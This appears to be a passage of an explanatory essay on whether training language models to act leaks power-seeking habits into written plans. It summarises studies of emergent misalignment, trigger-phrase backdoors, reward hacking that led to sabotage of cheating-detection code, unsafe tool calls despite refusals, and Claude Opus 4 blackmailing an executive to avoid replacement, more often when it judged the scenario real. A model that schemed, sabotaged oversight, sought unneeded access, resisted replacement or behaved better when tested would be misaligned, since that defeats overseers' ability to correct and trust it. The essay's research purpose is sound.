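A language model uses the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, whether it acts or writes a plan. Let θ stand for all of them, and let J(θ) be the average reward the model earns on tasks where it acts. A small training step of size α moves the parameters in the direction that raises J fastest. To a first approximation, its effect on a particular plan is

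change in log P(plan | plan-only request) ≈ α × ∇J(θ) · ∇log P(plan | plan-only request)

Each ∇ is a list of the effects of slightly increasing each parameter on its own. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The total is positive if the parameter changes that increase reward for acting also make this plan more likely.

Suppose training rewards a model for finishing long programming tasks, and it finishes more of them when it obtains broad access at the start. Training will then change the model's parameters so that it requests access more often. This makes "obtain administrator access" a more likely first step in a plan for the hospital if the model uses the same parameters to write the plan, but has no effect if it uses different ones. The total can also be negative, so the equation shows how a habit could carry over, but not that it will.

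Training can also affect plans more directly. A model trained to reason before it acts often writes a plan in its reasoning, carries it out, and earns reward if the task succeeds. Training then makes similar reasoning, including similar plans, more likely. A developer may therefore have graded thousands of these informal plans by their results, even if they never grade a finished plan that way.

Some habits that carry over would be welcome. A model that learned to ask before deleting anything might write plans with an approval step before each deletion.

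### What carried-over habits would look like

A suspicious step in a plan could have an ordinary reason. Researchers could change the request so that the reason no longer applies and check whether the step disappears.

| Step in the hospital's plan | A possible ordinary reason | A request that removes the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the outpatient rota as well | The two departments share nurses | State that they share no staff |
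| Give the planner access to payroll | Overtime costs affect the rota | Include the overtime costs |
| Keep that access after the project ends | Somebody may need to correct errors | Name an employee who will do this |
| Remove the managers' power to cancel shift changes | Cancellations cause delays | State that cancellations take effect at once |

The first step widens the scope of the work. The others secure access or make the plan harder to correct, so they would be more worrying if they persisted. But persistence alone wouldn't show that training to act was the cause, because a model could have learned the same habits from consultants' reports in its training text.

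### Training that spread beyond its task

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. The researchers trained GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the models questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the trained GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including dangerous advice and recommendations that AI rule over people.

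According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The insecure code requested for teaching was much the same as the code that produced the effect, so the models must have learned something from the circumstances in which the assistant supplied it. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. Those models gave harmful answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal without it. An instruction to plan could similarly act as a cue that brings out a habit or hides it.

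This is good evidence that training on one kind of output can change a model's advice on unrelated subjects. But those models learned by copying examples, whereas a model trained to act learns from reward. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, is closer to that case. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used for real models. The model learned to cheat, and its other behaviour worsened at about the same time. It cooperated with malicious users in test scenarios and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

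MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled conversations. It then behaved well in conversational tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. It's hard to infer from this how it would have behaved as a planner. A request for a hospital plan resembles a conversation because the answer is text, but the plan concerns a long task with obstacles, which is more like an agent's work. The researchers also found that simply stating during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the spread. As with the insecure code for teaching, the model's interpretation of the behaviour seems to have mattered more than the behaviour itself.

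OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports a milder result for a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on programming tests. The model scored 0 per cent on the main test for misalignment, but its rate of what the researchers call tool deception rose during training, while a comparison model's fell. A planner could likewise pass a general test of its values and still have picked up a narrower fault that appears only in certain plans.

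### Gaps between words and actions

What models write often differs from what they do, so people cannot always learn about a model's plans by studying its actions.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three. Each group contained the same request as ordinary chat, with tools, and with tools and added pressure to comply. Half the requests were harmful. The tools could, for example, place trades, retrieve patient records and change a student's grade, and fixed rules determined which calls were unsafe. For the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, Gupta and colleagues counted how often it made an unsafe call when it had tools.

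| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those leading to an unsafe call | The same, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Command R's low figure is weak evidence that it is safe, because it used a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The prompts with tools also named particular ones to use, so part of the gap could come from that wording rather than from the presence of tools. All five models are much less capable than the strongest ones now available.

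Gupta and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal that was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. Weaker activity also predicted unsafe tool calls fairly well in all five. But restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The same model therefore seems to behave differently partly because the presence of tools changes its internal state. A model might be more cautious when planning without tools than when acting with them, so a careful plan would be little evidence that the model would carry it out carefully.

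Some models refuse a harmful request and act on it in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 such cases even with the prompt that stressed authorisation, roughly 5 per cent of the harmful requests made with that prompt. They scored the refusal in the model's last message, so some models may have fetched the data first and refused afterwards. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that 33.6 per cent of models' harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn.

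*Before Retrieval Begins* also includes a small test of whether training on text changes how models act. The researchers trained models to refuse in text, without tool calls, and the models also made fewer harmful calls in three combinations of model and training method. The same method damaged other models. One began repeating fragments of tool calls, and two stopped using tools even for harmless requests. Each result came from a single training run. The test also doesn't show whether training a model to act changes the plans it writes, because it examined only the effect of text training on actions.

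A model's promises are no better a guide to its behaviour than its refusals. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), researchers asked three models how firmly they would keep to a policy and then put them under pressure to break it. The models expressed strong or absolute commitment in every run but broke the policy in 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of runs, so their promises couldn't be used to predict which runs would end in a violation.

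A gap between what a model plans and what it does can come from a lack of skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that models can describe the turn-taking that would solve a coordination game and then fail to take turns when they play. A planner might likewise write a sensible hospital plan and carry it out badly, even if its goals stayed the same.

Models may also behave differently when they think the stakes are real. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put models in a fictional company where an executive planned to replace them and they had found information they could use to blackmail him. In one version, the instructions asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded it was being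 tested. The model reached these conclusions itself rather than being assigned them, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Still, a hospital that tried out a planner on obvious exercises could overestimate how well it behaves.

### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments compares the plans a model writes before and after it is trained to act. That comparison would settle whether such training affects a planner that can only write.

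A developer could test this with two copies of one model. The first would get extra reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which involve no actions, and the second would get the same amount on long tasks with tools. The first copy is a control, because further training of any kind might change the model's behavior. Both copies would then carry out some tasks with tools and write plans for others without them. Raters who didn't know which copy wrote each plan would look for unnecessary access, wider scope and steps that make correction harder.

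Suppose the share of cases with at least one such step came out as follows:

| Setting | Trained on mathematics | Trained to act |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a task | 4% | 12% |
| Writing a plan, tools removed | 4% | 10% |

Training to act would have added 8 percentage points when the model acts and 6 when it only plans, so

carry-over = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75

If the model trained to act had stayed at 4 per cent when it wrote plans, the carry-over would have been 0, and removing the tools would have been enough. The researchers would need about 280 plans from each copy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 4 to 10 per cent.

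Researchers could add a third setting in which the model still has tools but is told not to use them, since some products work this way. They could also say in half the requests that software will carry out the plan automatically, and check whether this makes worrying steps more common.

### Planners that never learned to act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and his colleagues would avoid the problem by not training the system to act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a system called Scientist AI, which explains observations instead of taking actions to imitate or please people. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts account for uncertainty, so the answers are probabilities.

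The hospital could ask such a system how likely the average wait is to fall below 120 minutes if it opens a separate stream for minor injuries. In principle, the data and starting assumptions determine one correct probability, and training pushes the system towards it regardless of what the managers will do with the answer. A system trained to act, however, can succeed in many ways, and training may teach it to prefer one of them for reasons nobody intended.

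A base language model has never learned to act either, but it can imitate characters with goals, as Drexler warned. If asked for a hospital plan, it might write what an ambitious consultant would. Bengio and colleagues want a system that would instead try to explain the consultant's report, by estimating whether its claims are true and perhaps why somebody made them.

They also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes serious harm, and software would block the action if that probability was too high. The same check would work on a plan. It should catch the reclassification of patients if somebody asks how long patients will wait to see a doctor, because an accurate predictor would still forecast 240 minutes.

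The proposal is a research programme, so it doesn't include evidence that such a system could plan as well as one trained to act. There is some reason to doubt it. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5, whose reasoning was extensively trained with reinforcement learning, solved about ten times as many planning problems as GPT-4.1. The two models differ in other ways, and training a model to reason isn't the same as training it to act, but a developer who avoided all reward-based training would probably lose some planning ability.

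### Whether asking a predictor for plans brings agency back

Some people think this approach brings back the original problem. They argue that a predictor's answers are harmless only as long as nobody acts on them, and that once people follow its plans, it affects the world as much as any other system would.

Others reply that this overlooks what makes agents worrying. An agent selects its outputs to bring about a result, so if people start responding differently, it changes its outputs to get the same result. A predictor that aims only at accuracy doesn't do this. If the hospital decided to do the opposite of whatever the forecast favoured, the forecasts for each plan would stay the same and the hospital would get worse results. (This leaves aside forecasts that make themselves true, such as the one about nurses resigning.)

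The reply is convincing for questions about a plan that somebody else has written. It is less so when the managers ask the predictor to supply one. They might ask what plan a hospital had used, given that its recorded wait fell to 120 minutes. By Bayes' rule, the answer follows

P(plan | success) = P(plan) × P(success | plan) ÷ P(success)

Suppose 1 per cent of managers' plans reclassify patients and 90 per cent of those plans succeed, while 10 per cent of all other plans do. Reclassification then makes up

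0.01 × 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8 per cent

of the successful plans. A search for the plan most likely to succeed would choose reclassification every time, so a predictor that draws from the successful plans is much safer. But nobody gave it a goal to pursue, and its plans still lean towards whatever works on paper, simply because of how the managers phrased the question.

The lean grows as the goal gets harder. If only one in a thousand ordinary plans succeeded, reclassification would make up 90 per cent of all successful plans. As with a quantilizer, no plan can become more than 1/P(success) times as likely as it was before.

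The managers could restore a full search by having a program generate 10,000 plans, run the predictor on each, and return the plan with the best forecast. The predictor would be no more of an agent than before, but the program and the predictor together would be a planning service with a goal-directed search. Adding a program that automatically carried out the plan and fed back each week's results would make the whole system an agent.

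People on both sides accept that last step, and some consider such a loop as dangerous as training a model on long tasks. They disagree more about a single plan that people read before they follow it. One view is that this is much less worrying than the loop, because the predictor can't respond to what people do next. A more cautious view is that it is probably less worrying, but that people tend to use answers in the most obvious way. For example, someone who asks what code to put into a robot will usually put that code into the robot.
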